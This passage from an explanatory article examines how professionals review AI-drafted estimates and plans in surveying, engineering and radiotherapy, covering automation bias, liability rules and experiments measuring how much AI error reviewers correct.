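# Human-in-the-loop design for AI in high-stakes professional estimating and planning

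## Estimating and planning with AI, and the ways review can fail

Human-in-the-loop design means building an automated system so that a person takes part in its decisions, usually by checking an output before it takes effect. In professional estimating and planning, software drafts an estimate or a plan, called a proposal. A surveyor, engineer, clinician or dispatcher, called the reviewer, checks the proposal, changes it where necessary and answers for the result. The proposal takes effect only when the reviewer accepts or edits it. This assumes that reviewers will find most of the errors that matter. Researchers have tested that assumption mainly in medicine and aviation, and have found that reviewers miss more of these errors than one might hope.

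Estimating means putting a figure on a quantity, a cost, a value or a proportion. In a quantity takeoff, for example, a quantity surveyor measures and counts the materials in a set of construction drawings (square metres of plasterboard, number of doors) to price them. Pathologists also estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells.

Planning means choosing a set of actions that have to work together, such as a route, a course of treatment or a schedule. To plan radiotherapy, a clinician first outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan. The planning team then uses these outlines, called contours, to work out how to give the tumour a high dose of radiation while sparing the organs around it.

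### What current tools draft, and who uses them

According to the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), AI takeoff tools in construction now measure floor areas, count building elements and extract quantities from drawings or digital building models. Scheduling tools suggest timelines, allocate resources, raise risk alerts and compare scenarios. RICS describes the output of takeoff tools as a starting point for the surveyor and wants qualified professionals to review every final estimate.

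RICS reported in September 2025 that 45% of organisations did not use AI and only 1% had scaled it across their projects, based on more than 2,200 responses worldwide. Respondents cited a lack of skilled staff as an obstacle more often than poor data or trouble connecting the tools to existing systems.

Adoption is further along in radiotherapy. In *Contouring in transition*, Vorbach, Putz and colleagues (2025) surveyed radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries about autocontouring, in which software outlines organs and the treatment target. Of 163 respondents, 107 (about 66%) said it was in routine clinical use where they worked. The software mostly drafts outlines of the organs that the radiation should avoid. More than 90% of users had it outline organs in the head and neck, chest, abdomen and pelvis, while fewer than a quarter said that automatically drawn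 structures saved them time in outlining the target. Only 12% of the people invited took part, and those who already had the software may have been more likely to respond, so the true share of workplaces using it routinely could well be lower.

One of these surveys counts organisations and the other counts individual respondents, and both are more than a year old. Use has probably grown since. General-purpose AI systems, which can handle many kinds of task, have spread quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading systems each week, but this figure does not show how many use them to draft cost plans.

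### Why an estimate is harder to review than a yes-or-no answer

A yes-or-no decision, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, gives the reviewer one thing to agree or disagree with. An estimate or a plan usually has many parts, and each can be wrong by a little or a lot. A takeoff, for example, may run to hundreds of lines, any of which could be off by 2% or by half. The reviewer therefore has to judge how far off a figure must be before it is worth changing. The reviewer can also change a figure in the right direction and still leave most of the error in place.

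An estimating or planning problem may have several acceptable answers. Two estimators can price the same building differently and both have good reasons. Vorbach and colleagues note that hand-drawn contours in radiotherapy vary between clinicians, and that the same clinician will draw them differently on different occasions. When a proposed outline differs from the one the reviewer would have drawn, it may be a mistake or a defensible alternative. A reviewer who cannot tell which has a reason to leave the outline unchanged.

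Reviewers also find out late, if at all, whether an estimate or plan was right. A contractor learns what a building cost when the job is finished, and by then the client may have changed the design and the price of steel may have moved. If a tumour returns after radiotherapy, the contour may be the cause, but so may many other things. Someone who reviews proposals for years may therefore never know which of their corrections were improvements, or which of the figures they let through were wrong.

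Finally, one wrong input can make the whole result wrong, even if every later step is carried out correctly. RICS gives the example of a tool that extracts the wrong quantities or misses important elements because the drawings are incomplete or inaccurate, which makes the cost wrong. In radiotherapy, if the contour leaves out part of the tumour, that part may receive too little dose, which can affect whether the patient survives. If the contour is too large, or a nearby organ is poorly outlined, healthy tissue receives radiation that it should not have.

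These differences affect how far the research carries over. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out that most healthcare studies of over-reliance on software concern discrete decisions, such as whether to prescribe a particular drug, and that far fewer examine continuous judgements. Their experiment, in which 28 pathology experts estimated tumour cell percentages with and without AI, is an exception.

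### Three ways to divide the work

Designers can give the software one of three roles. It can decide, in which case its output takes effect without anyone's approval. It can propose a draft, which takes effect only once a professional accepts or edits it. Or it can check an estimate or plan for errors after a professional has made it unaided. For example, measuring (takeoff) software proposes when it fills in a bill of quantities, but it could instead check the surveyor's finished work and flag the rooms that have no flooring priced.

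The usual framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent, comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree. For the last two, the paper uses a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it goes ahead.

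A system that proposes sits around levels 3 to 5, and a system that decides sits at level 7 or above. Level 6 is harder to classify because the system proceeds unless the reviewer objects in time, so a reviewer who is busy elsewhere in effect approves. A checking system fits the scale poorly because the professional makes the decision and the automation only does analysis. Autocontouring shows why it helps to consider analysis and decision-making separately, since the software does nearly all of the analysis of the scan while the decision to use the contour formally remains entirely with the clinician.

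A system designed only to propose is in practice deciding if reviewers accept nearly everything without looking closely. When Vorbach and colleagues asked users how often they could accept an automatically drawn organ without correcting it, 27% said they could for 61–80% of organs, and another 11% said 80–100%. About 17% said that four out of five needed correction. High acceptance could mean that the contours are good or that clinicians have stopped looking closely, and a survey of this kind cannot show which.

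Designers often have the AI propose an answer for a person to assess. Rosbach and colleagues explain that this is done in medicine because mistakes endanger patients and the law on liability for machine errors is unsettled. Keeping the clinician in charge is meant to capture the software's accuracy and speed while leaving responsibility with a person. They add that the mere presence of a recommendation may sway the judgement of the person assessing it.

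### The names of the failures

Failed review can lead to commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is accepting something wrong that the system proposed, as when the takeoff lists 40 fire doors, the drawings show 14, and the estimator prices 40. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, the software fails to pick up a retaining wall, and the estimator, working down the software's list, never prices it.

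Both terms come from aviation research, and an early experiment illustrates them. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes having 80 undergraduates fly simulated flights in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button at points along a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong or fail to announce an event, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never followed any of them.

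The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They relied on it even though they knew it could be wrong. Students who had the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. The participants were undergraduates doing a game-like computer task with no professional licence at stake, so these figures should not be applied to practising surveyors. The medical studies address how professionals perform.

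Automation complacency and automation bias can both cause review to fail. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. For example, after a month of good contours, a clinician looks at only every tenth slice of the scan, although the software still makes a serious mistake every week. Automation bias is giving a system's output more weight than the evidence for it warrants, which can happen even when the reviewer checks the output. For example, an engineer works out that a concrete pour needs twelve days, sees that the system estimates eight, and drops her own figure without finding anything wrong with it.

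Researchers disagree about which of these causes produces which errors. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link errors after wrong advice to automation bias and errors after missing advice to complacency. The earlier review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias, and treats bias and complacency as overlapping phenomena centred on attention. It says complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The review's position is probably safer for designers, because a reviewer who prices 40 fire doors may have trusted the count over the drawings or never opened the drawings, and the finished estimate looks the same either way. The review also found both effects in experts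 as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented the bias.

The effort needed to correct an error also affects review. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI in general. Accepting a contour may take one click, while redrawing it means working through the scan slice by slice.

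Anchoring is the pull of a first number or plan on the final judgement. Suppose an estimator would have priced a job at £2.4 million on her own. She then sees a proposal of £1.9 million and settles on £2.1 million. Researchers measure this pull with the weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues define as

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate).

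In this case it is (2.1 − 2.4) ÷ (1.9 − 2.4), or 0.6. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 1 means that they adopted it completely, and a negative value means that they moved away from it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate. It also can't be calculated for reviewers who see the proposal at the outset, because they never make an initial estimate.

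A high weight of advice is a mistake only when the reviewer moves just as far towards bad advice as towards good. If advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate, moving about halfway towards it is generally reasonable, as Rosbach and colleagues note, and moving further makes sense if the adviser is known to be better. Anchoring is also easy to overlook in numerical estimates. If the right price was £2.4 million, the estimator above correctly saw that the proposal was too low and raised it by £200,000, but her estimate is still £300,000 short. Her firm will nevertheless have a record that she intervened.

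### Why a more reliable system can be harder to check

As the software improves, it should make fewer errors in total, but those that remain can become harder to find, partly for a simple arithmetic reason.

Suppose a system gets 40 lines wrong in a 400-line estimate, and the reviewer flags 70% of the wrong lines (the detection rate) and 5% of the correct ones (the false alarm rate). She flags 28 real errors and 18 correct lines, so most of her flags are justified. Now suppose a better system gets only 4 lines wrong and the reviewer's rates stay the same. On average, she will flag about 3 real errors and 20 correct lines. Roughly seven out of eight flags are now false alarms, and each takes time to check against the drawings.

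A sensible person responds to this by investigating fewer of them. That is partly justified, since a system with fewer errors needs less checking. But if her detection rate drops to 30% as a result, about 3 of the 4 errors will go through. The finished estimate is still better than the one from the poorer system, where 12 errors went through. However, the review now removes about one error instead of 28, so anyone who counts on it as a second line of defence has less protection than they think. Even 3 remaining errors can make the estimate badly wrong if one of them is a missing floor.

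The reviewer also gets less practice at finding errors when the system is better. With the poorer system, she sees dozens in a single estimate and learns where they tend to occur. With the better one, she may review several estimates before finding a handful, and over a long run of good output she learns to expect more of it. Wickens and colleagues studied the first failure after repeated exposure to automation that had worked correctly.

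The kind of error may also change. Developers will probably remove obvious mistakes early, such as a door 20 metres wide, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be plausible. RICS warns that takeoff tools can lack an understanding of site constraints or alternative construction methods. If lorries cannot reach a site and the crew has to carry the blocks in by hand, a tool with that weakness might produce a cost that is far too low, even though it measured every wall correctly and nothing in its list of quantities looks wrong.

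## Who answers for an AI-assisted estimate or plan

Suppose a contractor pays a surveying firm to price the job where the crew has to carry the blocks in by hand. The surveyor accepts the tool's figure, and the contractor wins the work with a bid based on it, then loses £150,000 on the job. Software cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so the contractor will claim against the surveying firm and possibly against the company that sold the tool. Most of the rules that would settle the claim were written before AI, on the assumption that a person made the judgement. This is a large part of why designers build such systems to propose estimates and plans for a person to approve.

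### Why liability favours systems that propose

In many places, only a licensed engineer may take charge of certain engineering work. The licensing board grants the licence to a person, whom it can question and punish. That person signs or seals the finished document, so the client knows whose judgement it contains. Professionals also owe their clients a duty of care, so they must work as skilfully and carefully as a reasonably competent member of the profession. If they fall short and the client loses money as a result, the client can claim damages. Professional indemnity insurance then pays, under a policy that covers a particular firm for particular kinds of work.

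A system that makes the decision itself doesn't fit this arrangement, because no one has exercised the judgement that the licence exists to control, and so no one can honestly sign for the result. The firm will also struggle to show it took reasonable care over a figure that no one looked at. When the system only proposes, the professional can adopt the output as her own, and the law can treat it much like a draft from a junior colleague. The Alabama Administrative Code, for example, defines "responsible charge" of engineering or surveying work as direct control, personal supervision and legal responsibility. The client must reasonably be able to presume that the licensed person is the one providing the service.

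*Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* reports little precedent for holding the organisations behind large language models liable for wrong medical advice, partly because many of these models come with disclaimers or advice to consult a professional. Physicians generally keep responsibility for the final decision, but not all of them think they should carry it alone. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

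All this settles who answers for the estimate. Whether the professional's review makes the estimate more accurate is a separate question.

### What surveyors have to put in writing

Surveyors have had detailed rules on AI since 9 March 2026, when the global RICS standard *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) took effect. It covers AI outputs that have a "material impact" on a surveying service, such as a summary that the surveyor relies on when writing a report, or a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault. A takeoff that feeds into a price would almost certainly count. A firm or member who concludes that their use of AI will have such an impact must record that conclusion and the reasons for it.

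The firm has to do much of the work before anyone uses the tool. It must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task, and keep a register of its AI systems with each system's next review date. It must also keep a risk register that covers wrong outputs, bias, gaps in what the firm knows about the system, and what the system does with the firm's data. Staff must update the risk register at least every quarter. The firm must also ask the supplier in writing for information that includes the type and extent of the supplier's liability. If the supplier provides little or nothing, the firm must record the resulting risks.

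Under section 4.2 of the standard, the surveyor must decide whether an output is reliable, using knowledge, skills, experience and "professional scepticism", and document the decision. The document must give any assumptions and the main concerns about reliability, with the reason for each concern and whether anything could reduce it. It must end with a statement on whether the output can reasonably serve its purpose. For a takeoff, a surveyor might write that she assumed the drawings were the latest issue, that the tool misreads handwritten revisions, that she measured the four revised sheets herself, and that the quantities are good enough for a tender. A qualified, named surveyor who accepts responsibility for using the output must prepare this document or supervise its preparation. If the surveyor concludes that the output isn't usable, the client must receive that conclusion in writing,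 with at least a summary of the reasons.

The standard relaxes this requirement for automated or high-volume work. Pullinger and Rowlands consider it generally disproportionate to scrutinise every output of such work, so firms must check random "dip samples" at regular intervals. Firms remain accountable for every output, including those they do not sample. The glossary does not define "output", which leaves some doubt about whether a 400-line takeoff is one output, which needs a written decision, or 400 outputs, for which a firm could argue that sampling is enough. The standard also gives no sample size, which is a question of how to divide review time.

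The firm must tell clients in writing, before the work begins, when and why it will use AI. The contract must also explain how clients can contest its use, seek redress and, if the firm allows it, opt out.

RICS will take the standard into account in disciplinary proceedings, and thinks judges and adjudicators are likely to do the same. A surveyor who checked an estimate carefully but kept no record could therefore be in difficulty.

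A client could receive a complete record even if the check was careless. The record shows that a named person considered the tool's reliability, but the standard does not require anyone to measure how many errors that person finds.

### What engineers have to control

US engineers work under the doctrine of responsible charge. According to Samsami's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, the model licensing law published by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) defines responsible charge as full professional knowledge of and control over the work, including the ability to answer questions about the decisions made. The model law does not mention AI, but NCEES (2025) has since adopted a separate position statement on using AI responsibly.

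The American Society of Civil Engineers similarly holds in its *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that civil engineers must keep responsibility for planning, design and construction, and that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. This professional society's policy has no legal force of its own.

State boards can go further. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) requires anyone using AI to oversee all input data and be able to reproduce the output without AI, though they don't have to do so each time. A surveyor could meet this condition for a takeoff by measuring the drawings by hand, even if that took a week. An engineer would find it much harder to meet with a tool that searches through millions of possible layouts.

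In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), an ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applies these ideas to a case. An environmental engineer whose mentor had recently retired used AI to draft a groundwater report and a set of design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the designs only a cursory review. The client found that the designs had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

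The board did not object in principle to either use of AI. It criticised the report because the engineer had uploaded the client's information without permission and left out technical citations. It judged the handling of the designs unethical because the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing them. In the board's view, AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and an engineer should treat the software rather like an intern, setting constraints beforehand and challenging its output.

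NSPE defines responsible charge as active involvement from conception to completion, and excludes reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them. On a strict reading, even an excellent check of a finished proposal would fall short, which could be a problem for the usual propose-and-review design. However, the engineer in this case supplied information to the software for both the report and the designs, and the board accepted that the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. The report and the designs differed mostly in how well the engineer checked them. It is therefore still unclear how much an engineer must do before the software starts drafting.

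The board also concluded that the engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though it favoured openness. A surveyor under the RICS standard would have had to tell the client in advance.

### Whether a clinician can review the basis

In the US, regulation of medical decision-support software depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and a 2016 law excluded some decision-support software from that category. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version from earlier that month.

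Software is exempt from classification as a device only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart-monitor traces. It must work with medical information. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

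The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs and how they built and tested it. The software should also point out relevant facts about the patient, including missing data. The FDA does not think that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also cites automation bias, which it says grows when a situation is urgent.

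The examples show how narrow the exemption is. Software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from a patient's diagnosis, age and preferences can qualify for the exemption if a clinician reviews and finalises the plan. If the same software also analyses brain scans, it is a device that the FDA will oversee. Autocontouring software is also a device because it works on images, however carefully the clinician checks each outline.

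The January guidance loosened some rules. Where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers just that one, provided it meets the other conditions. According to National Law Review, the FDA also removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third condition, but added urgency as a consideration under the fourth. The guidance is not binding, and whether software counts as a device does not determine whether a clinician was negligent in using it.

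### Oversight and defective products in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must build each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

These duties do not apply yet. Samsami explains that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through the product-safety laws in Annex I. The earlier date applies to software for dispatching emergency services, which Annex III includes.

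Most construction estimating appears to fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Samsami finds that the Act's list of critical infrastructure leaves out buildings, bridges and tunnels, and covers managing and operating infrastructure but not designing or inspecting it. Software that assesses whether a bridge is sound is therefore not high-risk, but software that allocates work to crews based on their individual behaviour is. For now, a quantity surveyor in the EU will find more about her duties in her contract and the RICS standard than in the Act.

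The EU's new Product Liability Directive may shift more of the cost to developers. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they were not careless. A patient injured by a defective contouring tool could claim against its developer, who could not reduce the compensation by arguing that the clinician should have caught the error. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses or claims by businesses, so it does not help the contractor who lost £150,000.

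### What happens if the insurer excludes AI

A professional can be liable for an AI-assisted estimate and have no insurance for it. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. The exclusion removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, it would exclude claims over a takeoff that a surveyor had produced with AI and then remeasured in full. An exclusion limited to outputs that nobody had reviewed would give firms a financial reason to keep a professional in charge.

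Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, regardless of when the firm did the work. An exclusion added at renewal could therefore remove cover for estimates a surveyor signed two years earlier.

Pullinger and Rowlands require firms to tell clients the extent of their indemnity cover for AI "if available". This at least forces a firm to check its policy before it uses the tool. Few surveyors seem to regard the law as an obstacle. Samsami reports that only 11% of respondents to the RICS survey named regulatory and legal uncertainty as a barrier, the lowest figure for any barrier. Samsami infers that the profession has not examined its legal position. That may be right, but the many organisations that were not using AI had little reason to examine it.

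### How mock jurors judge a professional who disagrees with AI

None of these rules settles how a court would treat a professional who rejected a correct proposal. Real cases are slow to provide an answer because most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge short invented cases, called vignettes.

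Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published one such experiment in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025. It had two groups, of 652 and 682 participants, and used two cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes five versions of each case. One version had no AI, and in the others the AI either also missed the abnormality or found it. Some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

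The second experiment in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, published in Nature Health in March 2026, used only the brain bleed case. The 282 participants read that an AI system had correctly flagged a scan as abnormal, but that the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the participants were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. The others were told that the radiologist had read it before seeing the result and again afterwards, and had missed the bleeding both times.

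| Experiment | What participants read about the brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM AI, 2025 | No AI | Just over 56% |
| NEJM AI, 2025 | AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| NEJM AI, 2025 | AI also missed it, error rate disclosed | About 33% |
| NEJM AI, 2025 | AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| Nature Health, 2026 | AI found it, radiologist read once | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
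| Nature Health, 2026 | AI found it, radiologist read twice | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI calls clear that actually contain an abnormality. Learning this rate made participants more lenient towards a radiologist who had missed the same abnormality as the AI.

Participants judged a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI system considerably more harshly than one who had no AI. Reading the scan twice removed most or all of that penalty. The difference between one reading and two was about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33, calculated from the counts), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reason for the difference is less clear, because the radiologist who read twice had formed an opinion independently of the AI but had also looked at the scan more often. A third version, with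 two readings after the AI's result, would help to separate these explanations. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. Whether reading the scan before seeing the AI's result also improves the diagnosis is a separate question about when to show the AI's proposal.

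Another experiment comes closer to planning because it concerns a chemotherapy dose. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended a US study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation of a standard or non-standard dose, and whose patient was harmed. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The researchers included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

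When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults rated physicians who accepted it 5.45 on average and those who rejected it 4.74. German physicians' average ratings were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, Tacconelli and colleagues found the ratings for accepting and rejecting it statistically equivalent in all three groups. The evidence for the German physicians is weak, because the 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.12 to 0.67 points, so the gap could be almost as large as it was for the standard dose.

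Vignettes like these measure first impressions. In a real trial, jurors hear lawyers and rival experts, examine the evidence and argue with one another before reaching a verdict. They may also have to decide whether the mistake caused the harm, which participants in the chemotherapy experiment were told to assume. Many disputes never reach a jury. In England a judge decides almost all professional negligence claims, and construction disputes often go to an adjudicator or arbitrator. The experiments therefore cannot predict how often a surveyor would lose a case over a rejected cost estimate.

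They may still affect how professionals behave. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a disagreement that turns out to be wrong will be used against them. Patients then bear the cost of unnecessary scans and tests. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings with the images, which would make a disagreement easy to prove. An estimator whose software logs every changed figure might feel the same pressure to leave the proposal unchanged.

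### Whether the reviewer takes the blame for the system

The case for making the reviewer answerable depends on her having had a fair chance of catching the error. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and responsibility, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over what happened. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the operator similarly protects the system and the organisations behind it.

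Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, makes a related objection to policies that require human oversight. In Samsami's summary, these policies give responsibility to people who lack the information, time or standing to exercise it, and so make a system look legitimate without controlling it. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

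A surveying firm could buy a takeoff tool, lower its fees because it expects to save time, and give the surveyor two hours to check 400 lines. If she misses a retaining wall, the file will contain a reliability decision with her name on it, but the firm's decision to allow only two hours may not appear anywhere.

Under negligence law, the surveyor has not breached her duty of care if a competent surveyor working carefully would also have missed the wall. In practice, this standard may protect her less than it seems to. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once jurors have been shown an abnormality and can see it themselves, it is hard to persuade them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. In the 2025 experiment, half of the participants sided with the patient even when the AI had also missed the bleed.

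Others besides the reviewer also have duties. The RICS standard makes firms responsible for choosing the tool, questioning the supplier and managing the risks. Employers usually pay when an employee's negligence causes a loss, and the Product Liability Directive will let some injured people claim compensation from developers. But these rules mostly determine who pays, and a licensing board can still discipline the individual who signed.

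Defenders of professional sign-off can also argue that a signature gives the reviewer power. An engineer who thinks a design is unsafe can refuse to seal it, and the project may have to stop. This safeguard works for a senior engineer with a supportive employer, but much less well for a junior one who would have to explain to her manager why she needs another week.

Samsami suggests stating review capacity as a number, comparing it with the volume of output, and letting auditors check the ratio. If it takes 90 seconds to check a line against the drawings, 400 lines take ten hours. A firm that allows two hours has decided that the surveyor will check about 80 lines, and the firm should have to answer for the lines left unchecked.

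## How much of a proposal's error professionals correct

A surveyor who has time to check only 80 lines may correct some of those 80 only partly. A simple way to measure this is the residual error share:

residual error share = error left after review ÷ error in the proposal.

The estimator who raised the £1.9 million proposal to £2.1 million, for example, left £300,000 of its £500,000 error, so her residual error share was 0.6. A share of 0 means the review removed the whole error, 1 means it removed none, and anything above 1 means it made the estimate worse.

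The best measurements come from doctors correcting software output in their own specialty. Construction has much less evidence of this kind, so the doctors' results are at best a rough guide to how much error estimators would correct.

### Physicians correcting bladder contours

A bladder changes shape as it fills, so last week's contour may not fit today. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the treatment team scans the patient at the start of each session, and software updates the contours to match the scan. A physician then corrects them, and the system calculates a new plan.

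*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well physicians make these corrections. Thirteen physicians at one German hospital worked on pairs of scans from ten treatment sessions. The first scan in each pair had a finished outline of the treatment target, and the physicians corrected the software's version of that outline on the second. Over three sittings, each physician corrected every case three times, each time starting from a different algorithm's outline without knowing which algorithm had produced it. Two algorithms reshaped the first scan's outline to fit the second scan, and the third copied it unchanged.

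The researchers also needed a correct answer that did not depend on another doctor's drawing, so they picked 13 short segments of the outline near fixed landmarks, such as the edge of the pubic bone or calcium deposits in the prostate. They lined up the two scans on each landmark and copied the original outline across at that point.

For each physician and segment, the researchers compared the corrected outlines from the two reshaping algorithms. The algorithm that began worse also ended worse in 151 of 169 comparisons, or 89%. If the physicians had removed the effect of the starting outline, this would have happened about half the time.

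In 119 of the comparisons, the physicians adjusted the worse outline more, but their corrections were too small. On average, 70% of the error remained, so an outline that started 10 mm out ended about 7 mm out. The share remaining varied widely between physicians, from 43% for the best to 103%, or essentially no correction, for the worst. Individual corrections also varied around these averages, typically by about 2 mm.

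The worse algorithm stayed worse about as often when the two outlines were far apart (91%) as when they were closer together (88%), so physicians did not appear to do better when the mistake was easier to see.

Pooling the physicians' work did not help much either. Guberina and colleagues combined the corrected outlines into a consensus for each algorithm and found that about 0.62 of the error remained, not significantly better than 0.70. Pooling cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but these physicians had all started from the same wrong outline, and their corrections fell short in the same direction. A firm that asks a second surveyor to check the same AI takeoff could have the same problem.

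The error left after correction also affected the calculated dose. Radiotherapy planners add a safety margin around the target to allow for movement and mistakes. With a 3 mm margin, 5 of the 13 test regions would have received too little radiation before correction, and 3 still would have afterwards. Reducing that to one took a 7 mm margin. The regions were small, typically about 1.4% of the target, so the effect on a whole course of treatment is uncertain. Guberina and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the margin should include an allowance for errors the physician does not correct. An estimator could similarly keep part of the contingency sum for errors that remain after review.

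### Why the share might be lower elsewhere

The figure of 0.70 comes from difficult cases. The researchers chose segments where the two reshaping algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm, so at least one had to be substantially wrong. The physicians had at most 100 minutes for ten outlines, and anyone who ran short of time would have corrected less. They also knew that no patient would be treated using their outlines.

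A more serious gap is that nobody drew the outlines from scratch. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the software misled the physicians or whether they would have struggled anyway. The weight of advice helps to show why. Rearranging its formula gives

final judgement = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × proposal,

where w is the weight of advice. Errors combine in the same way. Suppose the proposal is 10 mm out and the final outline is 7 mm out. If the physician would have drawn the outline perfectly on her own, w must be 0.7, and the software has spoiled a good judgement. But if she would have been 5 mm out in the same direction, w need only be 0.4, because 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 is also 7. In that case, much of the leftover error comes from the difficulty of the task.

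Outside the test segments, Guberina and colleagues had no correct outline to compare against, but they could measure how far apart the two algorithms' outlines were before and after correction. On average, about 75% of the distance remained. A physician's own opinion of a scan should be roughly the same both times, so most of the remaining difference probably came from the starting outline. This suggests that the software did bias the physicians towards its outlines. The median distance was only 1.8 mm, though, and a physician could reasonably decide that many of the differences were not worth fixing.

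### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues did record their experts' estimates before showing them the proposal. The 28 participants, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they estimated them again with an AI system's figure in front of them. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

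AI made the experts more accurate overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The AI round always came second, so practice may account for some of the gain.

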